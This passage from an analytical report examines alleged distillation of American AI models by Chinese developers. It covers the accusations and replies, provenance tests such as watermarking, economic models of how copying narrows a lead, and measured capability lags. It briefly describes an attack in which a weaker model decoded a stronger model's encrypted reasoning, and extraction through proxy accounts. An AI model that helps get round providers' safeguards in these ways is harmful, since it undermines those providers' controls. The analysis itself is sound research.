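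Some of Anthropic's claims are about intentions, which it can't observe directly in its logs. It infers that MiniMax set up a proxy service to collect training data, since a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax runs the service and offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. That is suspicious, but Chinese customers who can't buy American models directly would also want a service that sells only those. Anthropic is more tentative about Xiaomi, which it says may have offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro to gather sessions to replay. The bulk of the traffic to Claude began as the trial was ending, which fits this explanation, but companies often offer free trials for other reasons.

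OpenAI has published less. Johnson notes that its September post gives no technical evidence for linking the core of the activity to Moonshot, and that the company declined to share more "for security reasons". That reason is plausible, because describing the clues would help the next operator avoid leaving them, but readers have to take the accusation largely on trust. OpenAI is also unsure whether all the activity came from one group.

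Some evidence comes from outside the companies. In early July, independent researchers tested a related attack on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack no longer worked once the companies had acknowledged the researchers' report. This confirms that the weakness was real. The Stack reports that research on this kind of replay also suggested that Moonshot may have found a way to obtain reasoning from American models, and implicated Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

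All three accusers have a commercial interest in the dispute because they compete with the companies they name. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for US export controls on chips, which it has long supported. These interests don't make the counts wrong, but they are a good reason for someone with no stake in the outcome to examine the logs.

### Replies and government findings

In July 2026, before the September reports, Moonshot denied that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware. The denial and Anthropic's later accusation could both be true. Moonshot could have built K3 mainly by its own work and still collected Claude's outputs for part of its training, or for another model. Anthropic does not say which Kimi models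 used the data.

DeepSeek's 2025 denial is similarly narrow. It concerned only R1 and OpenAI's models, so it does not address Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek extracted Claude's reasoning in July 2026.

The White House took the American companies' side in a memorandum known as NSTM-4, which its Office of Science and Technology Policy sent to US agencies on 23 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). In it, Michael Kratsios blamed foreign entities, mainly in China, for campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, but Defense One notes that he named no companies. He wrote that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times, though ASIS International reports that they can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

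In September three American security agencies went further. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun, and dates the start of the activity to late 2024 or earlier. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. Their list includes StepFun, which is not among the seven companies in Anthropic's September report, but omits Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are. The agencies therefore seem to have drawn on more than Anthropic's findings, though they may well have counted some of the same traffic.

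According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also use the advisory to dispute DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training a model, saying that it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation. If DeepSeek did use such data, a rival without access to it would have to spend more to get the same model. The objection is not a reason to doubt the cost of the training run itself.

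On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the American allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. In May, Fudan University (2026) had likewise called distillation a widely accepted industry technique. The American agencies and Anthropic agree that the technique is legitimate, but they object to the false accounts, the broken contracts and the scale, which a general defence of distillation does not address.

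### From exchanges to training data

Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. For comparison, DeepSeek's smaller R1 models trained on around 4 billion tokens, by Epoch AI's count. The table applies the same range of tokens per exchange to Anthropic's other figures.

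| Company and report | Exchanges | Tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 each | Multiple of the data for R1's students |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February | 16.4 million | 164 to 410 billion | 41 to 103 |
| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion | 380 to 940 |
| Moonshot, September | 23 million | 230 to 575 billion | 58 to 144 |
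| DeepSeek, September | 12.1 million | 121 to 303 billion | 30 to 76 |
| Zhipu, September | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 9 to 21 |
| Xiaomi, September | 400,000 | 4 to 10 billion | 1 to 2.5 |

The token estimates could easily be ten times too high as a measure of useful training text. In a coding session, the customer's software usually resends the whole history at every step. If each of 20 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the 20 exchanges contain 210,000 tokens, an average of 10,500 each, which is within the range that Interconnects assumes. Only 20,000 of those tokens are distinct, and Claude wrote only some of them. The security agencies refer to billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which suggests closer to 1,000 tokens per exchange, but their wording is loose enough to fit a wide range of figures.

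Even a tenth of Alibaba's total would be an enormous amount of fine-tuning data. According to Interconnects, Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, and ten times as much would be quite reasonable. The combined traffic of Moonshot and MiniMax is, in Interconnects' view, large enough to improve a model meaningfully after pre-training.

Interconnects attributed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to a small team and judged their effect on the company's next model negligible. That was a sensible reading in February, but Anthropic later counted 80 times as many exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Small collections can also matter when they contain the right examples, as the 1,000 reasoning traces used to train *s1* did. If each of the 16,000 requests that OpenAI saw on 24 and 25 July had produced a good trace, they would have yielded 16 times as many traces as *s1*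 used.

These reports show attempts and volume, but not how much the followers' models improved. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student's abilities depend on the computing available to train it as well as on the number of outputs. Interconnects adds that using the outputs well is a research problem, since outputs from some teachers make students worse. To measure the improvement, an outsider would need to know which exchanges a company kept, how it trained on them, and how the same model performed without them.

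Anthropic found in internal experiments that distillation can significantly improve coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contained little about them. In February Anthropic went further and wrote that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The experiments make such a contribution plausible, but they can't show how much distillation contributed to a competitor's model that had its own pre-training and reinforcement learning.

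Interconnects doubts that distillation is crucial to what these companies achieve after pre-training, or that anyone can easily express its effect as a time gap. The agencies say it makes development "significantly" shorter, which could mean a month or a year, and the difference matters a great deal to a leader.

### Traces of the teacher in the student

A student model may contain evidence of where its training data came from. The simplest sign is that it gives a rival's name when asked what it is. Fine-tuning on another company's chat answers can easily cause this, since some of those answers include the name. But a base model can make the same mistake without any deliberate copying, because the public internet contains many conversations with ChatGPT and Claude.

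Anthropic's allegations add another explanation. If Moonshot sent some customers' requests to Claude, a person who asked "Kimi" for its name may have been talking to Claude. Anyone looking for signs of copying can rule this out by downloading the open-weight model and running it themselves. The same precaution is useful when measuring ability, because a test of a company's hosted service might partly measure another company's model.

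If a model never mentions a rival's name, that is only weak evidence that it wasn't copied from the rival, because a developer can search its training data for "Claude" and delete or replace the word in an afternoon.

Shared phrasing, such as the ChatGPT-style lists of the 2023 imitation models, is harder to remove. But two models can also sound alike because they learned from the same web pages, or because the people who rated their answers had similar preferences. If a model resembles one model more closely than others released around the same time, that is better evidence of copying than a general resemblance to AI writing.

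A provenance test measures how unlikely a resemblance would be between unrelated models. Li's comparison of wrong answers could serve as one. Suppose two companies' models both fail the same 40 obscure questions, and unrelated models that fail a question give the same wrong answer 5% of the time. If the two models were unrelated, they would agree on about two of the 40 on average, and on eight or more in only about one comparison in 1,400.

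That would be strong evidence of copying if the two models were chosen in advance. But someone who compared 50 models would have 1,225 pairs, and should expect about one such result by luck. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If both models learned their mistakes from the same unreliable website, eight matches might not be evidence of copying, so a careful tester would first measure how often models with no possible connection agree on those questions. Even a real match doesn't show which model learned from the other, or whether both learned from a third.

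A provider can make its model's outputs easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In a common design, a secret key marks half of the vocabulary as preferred at each point in the text, and the model chooses preferred words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the difference, but a student model trained on enough of this text picks up a weaker version of the same preference.

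Suppose ordinary text contains 50% preferred words and the student's contains 51%. In a sample of *n* words, the excess measured in standard deviations is

z = (0.51 − 0.50) · √n / 0.5 = 0.02 · √n

With 40,000 words, z is 4, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests if the words were independent. Repeated phrases break that assumption and make false alarms more common. If the excess is only half a percentage point because watermarked text made up less of the student's training data, the tester needs four times as many words for the same confidence. With an open-weight model, the tester can generate as much text as needed.

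A watermark is stronger evidence of a text's source than style is, because text is very unlikely to match a secret key's pattern by chance, but it can't show how the text reached the student model. Customers post watermarked answers online, where any developer's web crawler may collect them, so training on ordinary web data can be expected to leave a faint watermark. A strong watermark in the student's coding work would be harder to explain this way, especially if watermarked coding answers are rare on the web. The provider also has to keep the key secret, so outsiders can't repeat the test unless the provider gives the key to someone both sides trust.

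Rewriting the outputs before training would weaken most of these traces. Zhipu's case is a partial exception, because the company reportedly used Claude itself to clean Claude's reasoning.

Some developers say openly whose outputs they used. The *s1* paper names Gemini as its teacher, and the Shanghai researchers named OpenAI's o1. Interconnects says that Olmo 3's developers used large amounts of computing power to generate synthetic data, and that using any such data from a model one doesn't own is arguably distillation. These cases could help measure the error rates of provenance tests. A good test should detect Gemini in the *s1* student and find no trace of it in a model released before Gemini. A test that passes might still work poorly on a frontier model, because a rival's outputs may be a small fraction of the training data and mixed in with years of AI-written web pages.

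## How imitation shortens a lead, in models and studies of firms

### What copying costs in other industries

In 1981 Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first study of the cost of imitation, covering 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. They compared what each innovator spent with the cost of legally imitating its product, including research, new plant and marketing at launch. Mansfield reports in *R&D and Innovation* (1984) that, on average, the imitation cost 65% as much as the original and took 70% as long.

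Imitation costs varied widely. For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent, according to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. For one product in seven, copying was no cheaper than inventing, often because the innovator had know-how from related products and had not disclosed it in its patents. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, but for the other 14 the researchers relied on the innovators' own estimates.

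The 70% figure measures only the time from the start of the imitator's research to its launch. Suppose a leader takes 12 months to develop a product. A follower that needs 70% as long and starts on launch day will match it 8.4 months later. If the follower hears about the project three months before launch, the lag falls to 5.4 months.

Rivals often learn about a firm's new technology early. Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) and found that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how it worked within about a year.

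Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business how firms learn about a competitor's technology. The managers rated each method from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective):

| Way of learning | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research and development | 5.00 | 4.76 |
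| Reverse engineering (taking the product apart) | 4.83 | 4.07 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.62 | 4.58 |
| Hiring the innovator's researchers | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Patent documents | 4.01 | 3.88 |
| Conversations with the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

Reverse engineering reveals more about products than about processes because firms have to release a product to customers but can keep a process inside the factory. An AI developer likewise shows customers its model's behaviour but not its training methods.

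In 89 of 129 lines of business, the typical manager thought copying a major unpatented product would take one to three years. The most common estimate of the cost was 51 to 75% of the innovator's research spending. These figures are opinions, and managers in the same industry often disagreed about the cost. Managers also rated a head start as better protection than patents (5.41 against 4.33 for products). That rating was only weakly related to how long copying takes in their industry, so a head start can evidently be valuable even where copying is quick.

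Copying an AI model is in some respects easier than copying a machine. A manufacturer that takes a rival's machine apart has to understand it and then build its own, but a follower can train on a model's outputs without understanding how the model works. However, an AI developer has more control over its product after the sale. It can refuse requests or close an account, whereas a drug company can't stop a rival from buying its pills at a pharmacy and analysing them.

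AI products also change much faster than drugs. The 1981 study treats each innovation as finished, so an imitator that matches a drug after a year can sell its version for years. If a follower takes a year to match a language model, the leader has probably replaced that model already. For AI, it is therefore more useful to ask how large a gap remains while both developers keep improving.

### A simple model of the gap

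Let *G* be the score gap between leader and follower, in points. The leader gains *g* points a year. The follower gains *r* points a year by its own work, plus *k* times the gap by copying, because a follower that is further behind has more to learn from the leader. The gap then changes at a rate of

dG/dt = g − r − kG

points a year, and stops changing when

G = (g − r)/k

Suppose *g* is 15, *r* is 9 and *k* is 1.2. The gap settles at 5 points, or four months of the leader's progress. Copying then adds 6 points a year to the follower's own 9, so both developers gain 15 points a year. Without copying, the gap would grow by 6 points a year indefinitely.

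The value of *g* is roughly the yearly rise since 2024 in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per AI model. The values of *r* and *k* are invented to show how the equation works. A follower with an *r* of 12 and a *k* of 0.6 would also settle 5 points behind, but only 3 of the 15 points it gained each year would come from copying.

The gap takes time to settle. If the follower in the first example starts 10 points behind, it is still 6.5 points behind after one year and about 5.5 after two.

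Copying alone cannot take this follower past the leader. The benefit of copying shrinks as the gap narrows, and if the two ever drew level, the follower would gain 9 points a year while the leader gained 15. To overtake, the follower needs an *r* above *g*. Even then, copying would help it catch up sooner. With an *r* of 16, it would close a 5-point gap in about 1.6 years with copying and in five years without.

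Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion without using algebra. It argues that a developer with little computing power can overtake the leaders only by finding better methods and data faster than they do. It doubts that such developers will do this, because testing new methods takes computing power and richer companies can pay more for researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

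A follower may do better in fields where it has information that the leader lacks. In *What I learned this week* (Dwarkesh Podcast), Dwarkesh Patel describes how this could work for a company whose coding product runs on another developer's model. A customer may go back and forth with the model ten times before accepting a piece of code. The company can then use reinforcement learning to train its own model to produce the accepted version straight away. Patel thinks a model trained this way might become better than the one it learned from. In terms of the gap model, the customers' corrections raise *r*, at least for coding.

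### Holding models back

A follower can copy only the models it can reach. If the leader waits *h* years before releasing each model, its newest public model is *gh* points behind its best one. The follower's gain from copying is then *k*(G − gh), and the gap settles at

G = (g − r)/k + gh

A three-month delay adds 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 points to the gap in the example, bringing it to 8.75 points, or seven months. Customers would not notice the change, because the follower's model would still be 5 points behind the best model the leader sells. Comparisons of public models therefore understate the lead of a developer that holds models back.

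ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly argues that if Chinese developers gain about six months of progress by following American ones, and American developers then hold back their models for an extra six months, the balance between the two countries' best models may hardly change. ChinaTalk prefers to call this following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader, because it includes much more than training on outputs. Followers can also adopt efficiency gains that a leader has proven, or train on the same practice environments and specialised datasets at a lower price.

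A release delay does little to stop those other channels. Suppose half of *k* comes from the leader's outputs and half from ideas that spread through staff, suppliers and conversation whether or not a model is on sale. A three-month delay then adds about 1.9 points instead of 3.75.

In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could combine several software flaws into a working attack. According to Patel, a programme called Glasswing let companies use the model to find and repair weaknesses before the public had access to it. The restriction was for security, but a restricted release also leaves followers with fewer outputs to collect. Epoch AI expects that leaders could make distillation much harder by reserving their most powerful models for themselves or selected customers.

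Delaying releases costs leaders revenue. If a leader's revenue doubles every year because its models improve, releasing every model three months later lowers its revenue by about 16% at any given time. Selling to a few customers early would recover some of the lost revenue. ChinaTalk also expects delays to cost American developers money, but points out that this money would not necessarily go to Chinese developers.

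A leader with a close rival would lose more by waiting. If the leader waits six months and a rival with an equally good model waits only one, customers may switch to the rival, and followers can copy the rival's model. The leader would then have given up revenue without gaining much protection.

Even so, leaders may hold models back for other reasons. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, Anthropic and OpenAI have been debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, because many employees think the models are too powerful to release safely. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow or hold back releases even when this is costly, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

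### The price of copying

A follower may be able to buy the outputs it needs fairly cheaply. Patel supposes that it takes a trillion tokens to capture most of what a frontier model can do. At $25 per million tokens, the price he gives for Claude Opus 4.6, that would cost $25 million. He says he has no idea whether a trillion is right. Ten times as many would cost $250 million, similar to the hundreds of millions of dollars that CNAS gives as the present cost of a large training run.

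Mansfield's definition of imitation cost would include much more than this purchase. The follower also has to train a strong base model, work out which outputs are useful and run its own reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on computing for experiments than on final training runs, so learning from others has not spared them that expense. But CNAS notes that copying moves some of the work onto the leader's computers, which frees the follower's chips for other uses.

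The low price weakens one argument that copying works well. CNAS says that if these campaigns were not worthwhile, they would be "a remarkable strategic error" by capable companies in a fiercely competitive market. But a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training could sensibly pay $25 million for a small or uncertain improvement.

Some followers can avoid the expense of copying the leader directly. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has acquired a capability, others can distil it from that developer's model. This is especially easy if the model is open-weight, because a second follower can run it on its own computers, see its full reasoning and token probabilities, and has no account that could be closed.

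Suppose this second follower gains only 6 points a year by its own work and never queries the leader. It copies the first follower's open-weight model with a *k* of 3, because that model reveals more. The first follower gains 15 points a year, so the second settles (15 − 6)/3 = 3 points behind it. That puts it 8 points, or 6.4 months, behind the leader. Without the open model, it would fall a further 9 points behind each year. Blocking its access to the leader would make no difference, so to slow it down the leader would have to stop the first follower from copying.

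The leader can also learn from its followers. Epoch AI points out that companies with more computing power can copy those with less, especially when the smaller companies publish their models. The leader in the example might learn a more efficient training method from the first follower's open release, which would raise *g* and offset some of what it loses to copying.

### Losing value without losing the lead

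Cheap alternatives can reduce what a lead is worth even if the quality gap stays the same. Suppose a task done by the leader's model is worth $1.00 to a customer, and the same task done slightly worse by the follower's model is worth 90 cents. If the follower charges 30 cents, the customer comes out 60 cents ahead, so the leader can charge at most 40 cents. If the follower's price drops to 5 cents and neither model changes, the leader can charge at most 15 cents.

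Open-weight models make such price cuts likely. Anyone with servers can sell access to them, and competition among these sellers pushes prices towards the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The sellers did not train the models, so they have no training costs to recover. The institute, an American think tank that wants American developers to release more open-weight models, says Chinese models now win customers largely on price.

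*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models competition between an incumbent and a firm that distils the incumbent's model. It finds that distillation can help users by raising the quality of the models on offer. Users are harmed later if leaders earn too little from a new model to pay for the next one.

The older studies suggest that firms can still have an incentive to innovate when rivals copy them. In the 1981 sample, rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years, yet firms kept introducing new products, mostly because they expected a profit even if imitators appeared within a few years. An AI leader may have only months, so it has to recover its investment sooner or from customers who need the best model. Mansfield also found that industries where imitation is cheap tend to have less concentrated markets, which is consistent with several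 AI developers competing near the frontier.

### Where the model breaks down

The table shows how the first example changes when one assumption changes. Each row starts from *g* = 15, *r* = 9 and *k* = 1.2.

| Change | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 |
| Defences halve *k* to 0.6 | 10 | 8 |
| Copying can add at most 5 points a year | Grows by 1 a year | Grows by 0.8 a year |
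| The leader slows to 12 points a year | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both developers' own work goes twice as fast (*g* = 30, *r* = 18) | 10 | 4 |

The model treats *k* as constant, but leaders can change it. OpenAI has made its safeguards against distillation more like those it uses for biology and cybersecurity. *k* may not have fallen as sharply as the success rate of attacks in the company's tests, because followers can still collect answers and tool actions. Tighter defences would also take time to affect scores. If *k* halved tomorrow, the gap in the example would grow from 5 points to only 7.3 after a year and 8.5 after two.

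The value of *k* probably also depends on the gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student learns less from a teacher that is only slightly better, so copying may weaken as the follower gets close. If copying adds 0.12*G*² points a year, which matches the original rule at a gap of 10 points but adds less at smaller gaps, the gap settles at about 7.1 points instead of 5.

Some of what looks like copying may be ordinary catching up. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, used data from LM Arena, where people vote on models' answers, and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. They found that developers improve more in categories where they lag behind competitors. This fits the gap model, but in their theory developers can also bunch together at the frontier simply because further progress gets harder for everyone.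 If that explains part of *k*, followers would keep some of their catch-up speed even if nobody could copy. Raman and colleagues also found that developers keep their advantages in particular categories, which a single score doesn't show.

Another simplification is that copying takes effect at once. If a training run takes three months, as Epoch AI supposes, the outputs a follower trained on are three months out of date when the run ends. This adds *g* × 0.25 to the gap, as a release delay of the same length would. With both delays, the gap in the example is 12.5 points, or ten months.

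Computing power limits how much a follower can learn from the outputs it collects, so collecting more doesn't help once it reaches that limit. In the table, a follower that can copy at most 5 points a year falls steadily behind, because it needs 6 to keep up. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and Epoch doubts that such companies can make up for a difference of that size, even with all the methods open to them.

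A shortage of chips also reduces *r*, because the follower can run fewer experiments. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it has had less access to advanced chips since the US tightened its rules on renting them to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which relays that report, suggests that chip restrictions and better defences together could lengthen the Chinese lag to as much as nine months.

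If the leader slows down, a follower that copies slows down too. In the table, the follower's progress falls from 15 points a year to 12 because it has less to copy, and the leader keeps half of its lead. The leader would lose the whole lead only if its progress fell below the 9 points a year that the follower makes without copying. ChinaTalk likewise expects that American developers would lose a good part of their lead, but probably not all of it, if their computing power or their use of AI in research were restricted. One reason is that each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the step before. If capability rises with the logarithm of computing power, a developer that gives up half its computers loses only about 30% of what a tenfold increase would have gained.

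If AI speeds up research, the model might no longer hold at all. If it helps leader and follower equally, as in the last row of the table, the gap in points doubles but the lag stays at four months. But a leader has better AI models to use in its research and more computing power to run them. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the benefit as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

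Suppose each point of lead adds *s* points a year to the leader's progress. The gap then settles at

G = (g − r)/(k − s)

which is 10 points if *s* is 0.6. If *s* reaches 1.2, the leader's advantage cancels the effect of copying, and the gap grows by 6 points a year, as if the follower had never copied anything. Above 1.2 it grows faster and faster. Holding models back makes this more likely, because the leader can use a new model in its own research for months before anyone else can learn from it. Followers can use AI in their research too, and MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training, but a follower that has to rely on weaker models will probably gain less from them.

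## How far followers trail and how much of it copying explains

### Measured lags

Most published estimates of the lag compare Chinese developers with American ones. According to Epoch AI, every model to top the ECI since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

A gap on the index can be converted to months in two ways. At the start of December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.28, slightly more than the newest models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. The top score has been rising by roughly 15 points a year, so the gap of 8.7 points equals about seven months. Release dates give a similar figure, because the first American model to score higher than Qwen3-Max, OpenAI's o3, went on sale on 16 April 2025, seven and a half months before December.

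The second method's result depends on which dates are used. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and counting from the announcement adds almost four months to the lag. An Alibaba model released in July 2025 already had 145.26 points, so the lag on its release day was just over three months. (This is below the minimum Epoch AI states, so Epoch AI's method must differ somewhat.) By December the lag had more than doubled, because American scores had risen and Alibaba's had not. The scores are also uncertain. The interval for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is about 4 points wide, equivalent to more than three months of progress.

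Government testers have found similar lags. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It then reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a gap that multiplies the odds by 14. On tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

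Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found recent open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 tests of narrow skills, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), close to CAISI's result for the same model. The lag was somewhat longer on extended simulated attacks.

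Many people concluded that China had caught up when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, but the model still trailed American ones on two capability indexes. K3 beat leading American models at building the visible parts of websites in tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) used results from Epoch AI and Moonshot to calculate an ECI of about 155.5 for K3, which falls between two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months before it. K3 was less than two months behind on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which gives more weight to agents and short coding tasks.

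| Source | Follower | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
| AISI, reported by Clark | Open-weight models, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Estimated ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
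| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Later in 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the lag at six and a half months, and ChinaTalk put it at six to seven. On broad tests, the lag is roughly four to eight months. The shortest lags come from tests that a developer chose or that cover only a few kinds of work.

### Public tests and held-out tests

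A follower may look closer to the leader on public tests than on held-out ones, whose questions developers have not seen. CAISI used two held-out tests in its evaluation of V4 Pro. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language. The semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

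| Test | Held out | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | No | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| FrontierScience | No | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | No | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | No | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | No | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | No | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| PortBench (software) | Yes | 78 | 60 | 44 |
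| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | Yes | 79 | 63 | 46 |

V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 and 17 points on the two held-out tests, but beat it on four of the other six. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as models released only two months earlier. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad.

Test ceilings explain part of the contrast with GPT-5.5. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 are only 3 points apart on SMT 2025, but GPT-5.5's odds of a correct answer are about four times higher, nearly the same ratio as on PortBench. Ceilings can't explain why V4 Pro was ahead of Opus 4.6 on some tests and well behind it on others. With only two held-out tests, another possible explanation is that V4 Pro is bad at those two kinds of task.

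Copying could easily produce such a pattern. A follower chooses which questions to send to the leader's model, and it has good reason to choose ones like those in well-known tests, since customers compare models by their scores. Its own model then improves most on that kind of problem. The 2023 imitation models trained on examples in the style of Natural Questions are an extreme case. But a developer that copies nobody can get the same effect by writing its own practice problems in the style of the tests. Interconnects says that Chinese developers approach benchmarks differently from American ones, partly to win attention in the market, and that this makes them look closer to the Americans than they are.

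CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than on ARC-AGI, which tests abstract reasoning. This could be because programming skill is easier to extract from a rival's model, or because Chinese developers with limited resources concentrate on skills they can sell. CNAS accepts that it can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

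Kimi K3's performance was also uneven. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, and none tested hacking or work with very long documents. On Epoch AI's difficult mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers,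 and presumably rivals, would get less help from those models than these scores suggest.

A single public test can also make a lead seem to vanish. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between US and Chinese models' scores at 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The figure comes from LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. It measures a difference in scores near the top of one test, not how far behind Chinese models are in time. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

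### Other reasons for a short lag

Even if every test were held out, a short lag would not prove copying. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate Chinese capabilities built on domestic computing, talent and data from those that come from the United States. The latter come through distillation, but also through smuggled chips, practice environments bought from the suppliers American labs use, espionage, returning employees and the use of American models in research.

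80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers, puts most emphasis on chips. It says the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and argues that Chinese developers could not keep up without American chips. Epoch AI weakly favours a related explanation for the steady lag. It guesses that the ratio between the two countries' computing budgets has not changed much, so neither has the difference in capability.

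To see how this works, suppose that more chips and better methods together multiply the leader's effective computing power by ten every year. A follower that always has a tenth as much stays exactly a year behind without copying anything. If copying lets it reach a given ability with a quarter of the computing, its remaining shortfall is 2.5-fold, and its lag in months is

12 × log 2.5 / log 10 = 4.8

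If copying only halves the computing a follower needs, the follower trails by 8.4 months. But a follower with a quarter of the leader's computing power would trail by about seven months without copying. To tell whether a follower with a steady seven-month lag is copying, an outsider would need to know how much computing power each developer has and how efficiently each uses it.

### The dispute over copying's share

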